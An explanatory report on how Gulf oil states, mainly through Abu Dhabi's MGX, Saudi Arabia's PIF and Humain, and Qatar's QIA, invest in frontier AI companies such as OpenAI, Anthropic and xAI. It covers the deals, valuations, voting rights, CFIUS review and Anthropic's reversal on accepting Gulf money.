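# Hydrocarbon wealth and the geopolitics of buying into frontier AI

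## What are oil and gas states trying to buy?

Several states whose governments depend on oil and gas revenue are spending part of it on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar spend the most. Kuwait has moved more slowly, although its state fund is larger than Saudi Arabia's. All four belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, along with Bahrain and Oman. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, reports that all six members have a national AI strategy.

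The money begins as resource rent, which is what a state earns from oil or gas above the cost of producing it. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. The state collects this rent through royalties, taxes and dividends from its oil company. Much of the money goes to salaries, subsidies and public works. A good part of the rest goes into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, in this case one filled mainly from oil or gas income. Older funds also grow from their own investment returns. The rating agency S&P (2026) notes that the larger of Kuwait's two state pools has received only one small transfer from the finance ministry since 2018 and has otherwise grown by reinvesting what it earns. Saudi Arabia's fund also borrows. Gulf money invested in an AI company may therefore come from oil sold decades ago or from bondholders in Europe.

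Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. The companies that come up repeatedly are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. They need compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run their models. Some own it, while others rent much of it from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run cloud data centres at very large scale. Soliman argues that compute comes in grades. Training a leading model requires the newest chips, tightly linked in one very large installation with a steady power supply, and few countries can provide all of this.

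The industry measures such installations by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). This makes it possible to compare sites, but it does not measure how much calculation the chips do with the electricity, and newer chips do more. It can also cause confusion, because a figure may refer to a whole campus, a project within it or one phase of that project. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, describes a campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach 5 gigawatts. It includes a 1-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, whose first phase is 200 megawatts. In June 2026 none of this capacity was running, though the first phase was due to start up before the end of the year.

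### The funds and the people who control them

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. One of them, Abu Dhabi, owns most of the country's oil and its largest funds, and its ruler is also the federal president. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) is the old savings fund, which holds a wide range of shares, bonds, property and infrastructure. Mubadala has a more industrial role, investing abroad but also setting up companies at home. G42, founded in 2018, is a national AI champion, a state-backed company tasked with building a country's AI industry. MGX is the youngest of the four and buys into AI companies and infrastructure. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 launched it in 2024.

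The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls MGX a private firm, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it state-owned. State-controlled seems the fairest description, although the $49 billion MGX had raised for its first fund by July 2026 came partly from investors in North America, Asia and Europe. Soliman's figure of $100 billion for MGX was still a target in February 2026, according to Bloomberg.

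Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, leads most of this activity while serving as the country's National Security Adviser and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. He still held both posts in October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, a running list of official announcements, shows him chairing the boards of ADIA, the national AI champion G42, and MGX, which buys shares in American AI companies, and leading meetings of the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. He also chaired ADQ, another state fund, which the newer L'imad absorbed in January 2026. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* adds First Abu Dhabi Bank and the conglomerate International Holding Company to the businesses he oversees.

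He does not decide alone, at least on paper. Abu Dhabi's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs sets policy and approves the strategies of Mubadala and of Adnoc, the emirate's oil company, but their managers run them day to day. The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting of the Investment Affairs Council, which works under the Supreme Council. Sheikh Tahnoon led the meeting, which reviewed the results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and Adnoc. The same people also appear at lower levels. According to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), those at MGX's board meeting in October 2026 included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs Abu Dhabi's finance department.

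Saudi Arabia has a shorter chain of command. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Wealth Fund's Assets Under Management Jump, Returns Dip* (2025). In May 2025 he established Humain, the Saudi AI champion, with PIF's backing. The kingdom pumps about 9% of the world's crude, and Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, earns much of the income on which the budget and the fund depend. PIF's assets slipped from $913 billion at the end of 2024 to a preliminary $910 billion a year later, against a target of $1.09 trillion, according to Saba and Ramadan's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025* for Reuters.

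Qatar's Amir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appoints the board of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and reshuffled it by decree in March 2026. Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026) names Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al Thani as chairman and lists the ministers for finance, energy and commerce among the members. QIA backs Qai, the AI company Qatar launched in December 2025.

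Kuwait has a sovereign wealth fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), but no national AI champion. The State Minister for Economic Affairs and Investment chairs KIA, and the oil minister and the central bank governor are automatically on its board. According to KIA's *About KIA*, the board also has seats for five outside investment specialists, at least three of whom should hold no public office. KIA keeps the total value of its assets secret. The figure usually cited is an estimate by Global SWF, a firm that tracks state investors. Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) reports that estimate as of November 2026.

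| Fund | State | Assets | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | about $1,187bn (estimate) | June 2026 | The National |
| KIA | Kuwait | about $1,002bn (estimate) | November 2026 | Universal Asset Owners |
| PIF | Saudi Arabia | $910bn (preliminary) | end of 2025 | Saba and Ramadan |
| QIA | Qatar | about $580bn (estimate) | March 2026 | Doha News |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | $385bn | end of 2025 | The National |
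| L'imad | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | over $263bn | June 2026 | The National |

The six funds hold roughly $4.3 trillion, but that total is a poor guide to what the states can spend on AI because nearly all of it is already invested elsewhere. MGX's first fund equals a little over 1% of the total. KIA had put about $3 billion into AI over five years, according to the Global SWF report covered in The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*. That is about 0.3% of KIA's assets.

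### Four different purchases

In headlines about the Gulf, "buying into AI" covers four things that a state can have separately: shares in AI companies, domestic data centres, locally developed models and political standing with Washington.

Shares are the quickest to acquire, provided the company will sell. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind. By June 2026 MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, QIA in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain in xAI. A shareholder gains if the company's value rises, and needs no chips or power stations of its own. Oman is the clearest case. Its state fund invested in xAI in December 2024, yet the country has no national AI champion and almost no computing capacity for training a frontier model. It has kept out of the race for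 gigawatt-scale data centres, and its government has preferred to back chip design and assembly.

A data centre at home puts the machines on the state's territory, under its laws and on its grid, though another party may own them. Amazon opened its first Middle Eastern cloud region in Bahrain in July 2019, but hosting it had not made Bahrain an AI developer almost six years later. A Boston Consulting Group ranking cited by Soliman still placed the country among the region's "AI Practitioners", a tier below Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with its AI programmes at an early stage.

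Planned data-centre capacity also far exceeds what has been built. Soliman reports that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity. He also cites a forecast that all data centres in the six Gulf states will reach 3.3 gigawatts by 2030, three times the level at the time. If the forecast is roughly right, most of the planned capacity will arrive after 2030 or not at all.

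Some states also train their own models. A state that does so holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can decide how well the model handles Arabic and what it will discuss. The UAE has its Falcon models, Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, and Qatar has Fanar, but none of these is a frontier model. The Qatar Computing Research Institute released Fanar in December 2024, a full year before Qatar had a national company for building compute. The institute could make a respectable Arabic model with what it had, but a frontier model needs far more computing power than Qatar had.

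Standing with Washington is the hardest to measure. It includes permission to import advanced American chips, which requires an export licence, as well as defence cooperation and a hearing in the White House. President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced agreements on chip sales, cloud services and data centres, including the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock dates the UAE's first shipment of Nvidia chips for that campus to May 2026, so the UAE had the president's goodwill for about a year before it had the hardware. Investment is not the only way to gain this standing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in 2026 that the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict. If that support led to the change, it secured something that buying shares would not have.

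### The reasons the governments give

Oil and gas states are trying first to buy a source of income for after oil. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) coded the six national AI strategies, dated 2018 to 2024, and found them tied to wider national plans for economic diversification. The strategies' shared goals were growth, better public services and regional leadership in responsible AI. Saudi Arabia's plan is Vision 2030, launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil revenue. PIF (2026) lists AI among the international themes of its 2026 to 2030 strategy, along with the energy transition, advanced manufacturing, and sport and entertainment. In Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, proceeds and deployments in 2025*, Khaldoon Al Mubarak also links his fund's work on AI to diversification.

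The UAE also wants AI to account for 40% of its GDP by 2031, while Saudi Arabia's target for 2030 is only 12%. The gap is so wide that the two governments are probably counting different things.

Albous and colleagues do not list security among the strategies' common aims, but it appears in agreements with the United States. The UAE and Washington, for example, set up the AI Acceleration Partnership in 2025 partly to secure supply chains. In the account of Soliman, who writes as an analyst and not for any Gulf government, the Gulf for decades supplied oil in return for American protection. Gulf governments now also commit to American chips, cloud services and technical standards rather than Chinese ones, and expect a closer partnership in return. He calls this "compute-for-alignment" and says it carries no automatic promise of defence. He also expects Gulf leaders to want AI for their own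 armed forces and intelligence services.

These states seek prestige more openly. The UAE created a ministry for AI in 2017, and official texts routinely use the word "leadership", whether regional or global. At an MGX board meeting in 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon spoke of the firm's global role and of a more abundant future for all (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd board meeting of 2025*, 2025). Kuwait's fund, KIA, describes its task more plainly as safeguarding the financial wealth of present and future generations of Kuwaitis, and AI is one of its many investments.

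## What have their sovereign wealth funds bought so far?

Gulf states were large technology investors before ChatGPT existed, and their best-known earlier investment still affects how people judge their current bet on AI. In 2017 the Japanese group SoftBank launched its first Vision Fund, with $93 billion to invest in technology companies. Saudi Arabia's PIF had promised $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion, together nearly two-thirds of the total. SoftBank ran the fund and chose the companies.

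The Vision Fund's most notorious investment was WeWork, a shared-office company that later went bankrupt. Hancock recalls that financial analysts criticised the Gulf funds for backing speculative Silicon Valley ventures instead of property, infrastructure and listed shares, and she thinks some of the criticism was fair. The Vision Fund also owned almost 5% of Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips, but had sold the whole stake by early 2019.

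SoftBank's Vision Fund business reported a record profit in the year to March 2021, then lost more than that over the next two years. Those results are a poor guide to what PIF and Mubadala made, because much of their money was invested in preferred units that paid a fixed 7% a year. These units partly protected them from the losses but gave them no share in any large gains.

### MGX's first fund

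MGX picks companies itself, partly with outside investors' money. On 1 July 2026 it closed its first fund at $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜), a Chinese article that follows Bloomberg's reporting, lists the backers as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had long supplied capital to other people's funds but had never raised outside money on this scale. Reddy, writing for the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, quotes Bloomberg's view that raising outside money sets MGX apart from traditional Gulf funds, which largely invest government money.

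*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the money as coming from outside investors, but Semafor counts regional sovereign wealth funds among the contributors. A neighbouring state's fund or another Abu Dhabi fund is outside MGX but not private. The press reports give the investors' types and regions but not how much came from each, so they don't show how much of the $49 billion comes indirectly from oil.

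The $49 billion is a total of commitments, which investors in a fund of this kind normally pay in when the manager asks, often over several years. A fund "closes" when it stops taking new investors, regardless of how much it has spent. MGX had already spent some of the money before the close, on investments in 14 companies, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Bloomberg. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists investments including OpenAI, SpaceX, two data-centre operators (Khazna and Vantage), TikTok and the crypto exchange Binance, so the fund is not purely for frontier AI. According to 卜's article, MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. At that pace $49 billion would last about five years.

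Outside money lets MGX join larger deals than Abu Dhabi might want to finance alone. In exchange, the other investors receive a share of the fund's returns. Managers of such funds normally charge a fee and keep a share of the profits, and if MGX does the same, Abu Dhabi also earns money from investing other people's capital.

### The record, deal by deal

MGX began with OpenAI. The law firm Akin, in *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*, describes MGX as a significant investor in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of 2024 (a round is a sale of new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price). Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX made its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI in March 2026, when it co-led a $122 billion round. MGX had therefore bought OpenAI shares at least six times before autumn 2026, and the table below lists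 only the best-documented purchases.

Abu Dhabi first bought into Anthropic through the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX, an early Anthropic shareholder. Court filings show that a company tied to Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares from FTX's estate in March 2024. MGX held its own stake by February 2026, when it co-led a $30 billion round. It bought more shares in May and again in November, when Anthropic went public. The Qatari fund QIA appeared in the public record before MGX, when Anthropic named it among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025.

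The holdings in xAI became holdings in SpaceX after the two companies merged. QIA took part in xAI's $6 billion round of December 2024, alongside Oman's state fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding. MGX and Saudi Arabia's Humain both took part in the $20 billion round of early 2026. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) dates that round to January, while Hancock puts Humain's investment in February. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, had owned SpaceX shares since 2022, when it was a rocket and satellite business. SpaceX now also leases out computing capacity, and MGX's directors highlighted the growth of that revenue when they reviewed the holding in October 2026.

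At the same meeting, the directors went over MGX's part in a $5 billion funding round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data. MGX also has smaller interests further from the frontier. It has invested in two rounds for the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and is planning a data-centre campus in France with the AI developer Mistral.

The purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which runs data centres in the United States, was different because the buyers took the whole company. The group was led by Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the asset manager BlackRock, and MGX invested alongside (Bloomberg, *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet*, 2025). The group signed in October 2025. It completed the purchase nine months later and committed a further $5 billion to expansion (Rahman, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn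 for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, 2026). Kuwait also has a small stake through KIA, which BlackRock announced had joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, one of the buyers.

| Fund | Company | Date | Size of round or deal | Valuation | Fund's role | Fund's own cheque | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | significant investor | undisclosed | Akin |
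| QIA | xAI | December 2024 | $6bn | not announced | investor | undisclosed | Hancock |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | investor | undisclosed | Anthropic |
| MGX | xAI (now SpaceX) | January 2026 | $20bn | not announced | investor | undisclosed | Ya Libnan |
| Humain | xAI (now SpaceX) | early 2026 | same $20bn round | not announced | minority investor | $3bn | Hancock |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | co-lead | undisclosed | Varghese |
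| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | co-lead | undisclosed | Ya Libnan |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | investor | undisclosed | Varghese |
| MGX, with partners | Aligned | signed October 2025, completed July 2026 | $40bn | same, including debt | joint buyer | undisclosed | Rahman |
| MGX | Databricks | reviewed October 2026 | $5bn | $190bn | investor | undisclosed | Varghese |
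| MGX | OpenAI | November 2026 | $11bn (first part) | $1.25tn | investor | undisclosed | Reuters |
| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026 | $81bn public offering | about $1.5tn at the offer price | buyer | undisclosed | Varghese |

Only one row of the table shows how much the fund itself invested. Humain put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round, or 15% of the total, so crediting it with the whole round would overstate its investment by a factor of almost seven. The same mistake would be worse for MGX, because the four rounds it joined between January and May 2026 totalled $237 billion, nearly five times the size of its first fund.

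The title of co-lead does not settle the matter either. A lead investor helps set the price, attracts other investors and often invests a large sum, but several investors can share the title. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others in the March round that MGX co-led.

Valuations can also mislead. Some include the money investors have just put in, while others exclude it. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March included $122 billion of new investment, so the company was valued at $730 billion beforehand. The $40 billion figure for Aligned is an enterprise value, which adds a company's debts to the value of its shares. The buyers may therefore have paid far less than that in cash, and MGX contributed only part of the payment.

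A funding round also shrinks the stake of every existing shareholder who doesn't take part. In March 2026 OpenAI's new investors received about 14% of the company ($122 billion divided by $852 billion), so an existing holder of 1% who bought nothing was left with 0.86%. Some of MGX's repeat buying must therefore have only offset this dilution. The same money also buys far less of these companies now than it did earlier. One per cent of OpenAI cost about $1.6 billion at the 2024 valuation, $8.5 billion in March 2026 and $12.5 billion that November.

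### OpenAI's autumn round

The November purchase started out much larger. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion. By 5 October it was discussing as much as $10 billion with a group of UAE funds, including MGX, and another part of the raise with BlackRock. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026), which follows a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI was by then presenting a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, before the new money, as fixed. Investors normally submit terms and a lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company, but OpenAI had no lead investor.

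Sentiment towards AI companies cooled during October, and OpenAI cut both the sum it was seeking and its valuation. It was also expanding its other business in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported on 3 November that the company had signed agreements there with the government, state investors and energy companies while the regional funds were still discussing the round. Three days later, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that the UAE group was expected to be the largest investor, with a promise of several billion dollars. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million. By then OpenAI planned to raise up to $20 billion in two parts.

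OpenAI received the first part of the funding, $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, on 6 November. Citing unnamed investors, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that MGX and SoftBank had taken part. SiliconANGLE reported that a second part of up to $9 billion might follow in the following weeks.

It is unclear how much of the $11 billion came from Abu Dhabi. If SoftBank and Coatue paid only the amounts under discussion, the UAE group could have supplied most of it, but no source confirms that. In October, the $10 billion figure for UAE investment in OpenAI was an upper limit that several funds had discussed jointly, not a sum they had paid, and the round then shrank by at least a third.

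It also suggests that OpenAI needed the money more than MGX needed the shares, at least at the original price. Investors who waited a month bought in at about 11% below the October figure. SiliconANGLE cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. The $11 billion from the first part of the autumn round would cover less than 2% of that.

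### The pledges of 2025

Gulf governments promised even larger sums in 2025. In March the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, it announced a $600 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia and an "economic exchange" with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion. In November the Saudi crown prince said he would raise his country's commitment to almost $1 trillion.

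Very little of this was specifically about AI, and much of it was not investment. The White House counted nearly $142 billion of arms sales towards the Saudi figure and an order for Boeing aircraft towards the Qatari one. Such purchases don't give a state shares that might pay for its government after oil. The clearest AI item on the Saudi list was a plan by the company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States.

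The totals also look oddly large next to the funds' assets. Qatar's figure is about twice QIA's estimated assets. The UAE's is roughly three-quarters of the combined assets of ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad. The UAE would have to invest $140 billion a year in one country to meet its pledge at an even pace.

None of the three governments appears to publish a tally of what it has paid, so a check has to start from the deals that have closed. For the UAE, a deliberately generous count would include all of MGX's first fund ($49 billion), the full price of Aligned ($40 billion) and all of the promised expansion ($5 billion), for a total of $94 billion. That is under 7% of the $1.4 trillion and less than a single year's instalment, even though it includes money from BlackRock and foreign pension funds, some investments outside the United States, and commitments that MGX may not have called in yet. Humain's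 $3 billion for xAI is 0.5% of Saudi Arabia's original $600 billion.

The AI deals on record can account for only a small fraction of the headline sums, so those sums are a poor measure of how much Gulf money has reached AI companies. This does not prove that either state is behind on its pledges, which also cover energy, manufacturing and much else, and have years to run. Funds such as ADIA also routinely buy American assets without announcing it.

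Promises by individual companies are only slightly easier to track. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX as one of four initial equity funders of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. (Stargate UAE is a separate, later project.) The $500 billion was a target for the whole venture, including money it had yet to borrow or raise, and MGX has not disclosed how much it has paid in. The Aligned deal gives more reason to trust such announcements, because the buyer and price were named and the purchase was completed within a year.

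### The gain on Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a public offering at $83 each, and closed that day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that closing price. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 界面, adds that the holding would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic shareholders.

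MGX did not say how much of Anthropic it owns, but its shares must have been worth at least as much as its $20 billion unrealised gain, which is their value minus what it paid for them. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the value of the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that close, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of Anthropic, or about 206 million shares.

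The true figure is higher, because MGX paid for its shares. How much higher depends on the average valuation at which it bought. If that average was *A* billion dollars, MGX's share of the company is 20 / (1,750 − *A*). This formula ignores the new shares that Anthropic issued between MGX's purchases and the first day of trading. Accounting for them would raise the result a little.

| Average valuation at purchase | What MGX paid | Value of its shares on 19 November | Share of Anthropic |
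|---|---|---|---|
| close to zero (the minimum) | close to nothing | $20bn | 1.1% |
| $380bn, as in February 2026 | $5.5bn | $25.5bn | 1.5% |
| $965bn, as in May 2026 | $24.6bn | $44.6bn | 2.5% |

The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that MGX had spent the equivalent of half its first fund on one company, when it reportedly planned to invest no more than $10 billion a year in total. MGX also told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive. A stake of between 1% and 2% seems most likely, but that is a guess based on MGX's habits, not on a disclosure. MGX had also just bought more shares in the public offering. Those had gained only 17%, so they added much more to the size of the stake than to the gain.

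The $20 billion figure does not show how much MGX invested, what influence its shares give it over Anthropic, or how much of the profit belongs to Abu Dhabi, since outside investors would have a claim on anything MGX holds through its first fund. It also excludes other Gulf interests in Anthropic. QIA has its own shares, and the Mubadala affiliate that bought from FTX may still have some. MGX chose to publicise its gain on a company whose price had just jumped, and one good result is little evidence of how its other purchases have done, as PIF and Mubadala learned when the Vision Fund had its record year.

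Above all, the gain is on paper. Large shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and the price moves in that time. Terrats, in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), notes that the shares fell below $83 within a week, which would have cut MGX's gain by at least $2.9 billion. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If MGX had sold nothing, its gain by then was about $25 billion or more.

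## What does a stake in an AI company give the state that owns it?

A shareholder might get four things from a company: a financial return, a say in running it, information about its business, and preferential access to its products. The public record on the Gulf stakes covers returns well, votes fairly well, and information and access poorly.

MGX has a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic, which seems to be the only figure a Gulf fund has given for its return on a leading AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, reports that the company plans no dividends. MGX and QIA can therefore cash in their gains only by selling shares. MGX has probably also done well on its first OpenAI shares, which it bought at about an eighth of the company's November 2026 valuation,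 though dilution means the price of each share has risen less than eightfold.

### Votes and board seats

Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 divides the company's stock into five classes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the final prospectus divides board seats. The table leaves out Class E, which is for employees.

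| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | yes |
| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects four of the seven directors | no |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires it | yes |

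The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats alone if they agree. The trust's few trustees choose their own successors. No seat is reserved for an investor. Lichtenberg quotes a passage of the filing in which Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will not normally change any result.

MGX bought Class A shares in Anthropic's public offering. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company in non-voting shares, Google 13.4%, and the company's own charitable fund about 5%, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the stock with a vote. If MGX's earlier shares are also Class A, a stake of 1% to 2% in the whole company would be 1.5% to 3% of Class A, or about 0.7% to 1.5% of the general vote. MGX would then have more votes than Amazon, but too few to decide anything.

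There are two exceptions. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, their votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders could then decide three seats, but the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, a power outside investors do not have.

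OpenAI's investors have little formal power either. Its non-profit foundation has appointed the board since the company restructured in October 2025. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. No Gulf backer is known to have a seat on any of the three boards.

### Information and access

Investors in private companies usually negotiate a right to regular accounts, and large investors sometimes get budgets or a right to inspect the books. Anthropic had an agreement of this general kind, an investors' rights agreement that *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among the 33 documents attached to the company's S-1. Information rights normally lapse when a company lists, and American rules then forbid the company to give important news to favoured shareholders before everyone else.

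Varghese reports that at their October 2026 meeting, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Any investor would want this information, and much of it had already reached the press. The companies' training methods, the capabilities of their unreleased models and, above all, the model weights would matter more to a state building its own AI industry. Nothing on the public record shows that a Gulf shareholder has received any of these.

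Preferential access is just as hard to find. OpenAI's most advanced open models run in Saudi data centres, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), but anyone can download these models, so running them does not require a stake in OpenAI. In the French data-centre venture that MGX is planning with Mistral, MGX is supplying capital, but Mistral, the AI developer, has priority access to the computing capacity. One would expect the reverse if investors were buying preferential access.

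Phenomenal World also argues that the Gulf's older technology holdings brought little technology transfer and left local firms far from the frontier, and that this helps explain why Gulf governments now want data centres at home. These governments have gained access to chips and computing capacity mostly through separate contracts, such as the one for Stargate UAE, and a state could sign such a contract without owning any shares.

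### How American investment review treats a passive stake

One reason these rights are limited is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, attach conditions, or refer it to the president, who can block the purchase or order the buyer to sell.

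CFIUS originally reviewed purchases that gave a foreigner control of a business. In 2018 Congress allowed it to review some minority stakes as well, in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI developer probably falls into at least one of these groups. CFIUS can review a stake of any size in such a company if the investor also gets a board seat, an observer's place on the board, the right to nominate someone to either, access to technical information that is not public, or a role beyond voting shares in important decisions about the technology or the data.

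CFIUS normally cannot review a stake without these rights unless it amounts to control. The rules on control exempt a holding of 10% or less of the votes if the investor holds it purely as a passive investment. But even a fund with 1% can face review if it has a board observer, so 10% is not a general safe limit. A buyer must also notify the committee in advance if a foreign government has a large interest in the buyer and the buyer is taking at least 25% of the votes. MGX and QIA are far below that threshold in Anthropic.

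President Trump's investment policy memorandum of February 2025 welcomed passive money from all foreign investors, meaning money that brings no governance rights, managerial influence or access to non-public technology. It also promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from America's adversaries.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has used its powers against Gulf investors in AI. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up also backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosperity7 had led a funding round of only $25 million, so even small investments can be undone. The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has examined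 the purchases by MGX, QIA or Humain.

The rights that would make a stake most useful to a foreign government are largely the ones that make a review more likely. Both the company and a fund that wants to join a fast-moving funding round therefore have good reason to leave those rights out of the deal.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made its first public decision about Gulf money in March 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. Anthropic refused to accept Saudi Arabia as a buyer, citing national security, according to a CNBC report later cited by The American Bazaar. But a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala was the largest buyer in the same sale. The shares it bought carried no votes, and its payment went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic.

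Later accounts describe the original policy more broadly than CNBC did. Semafor says Anthropic ruled out money from the whole region, and Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei not thrilled about it but admits accepting investment* describes a stance against funds from authoritarian nations. The sale to Abu Dhabi fits CNBC's version better, though Anthropic may have distinguished between tolerating a shareholder and asking one for money.

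In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED made the message public in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei admitted that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

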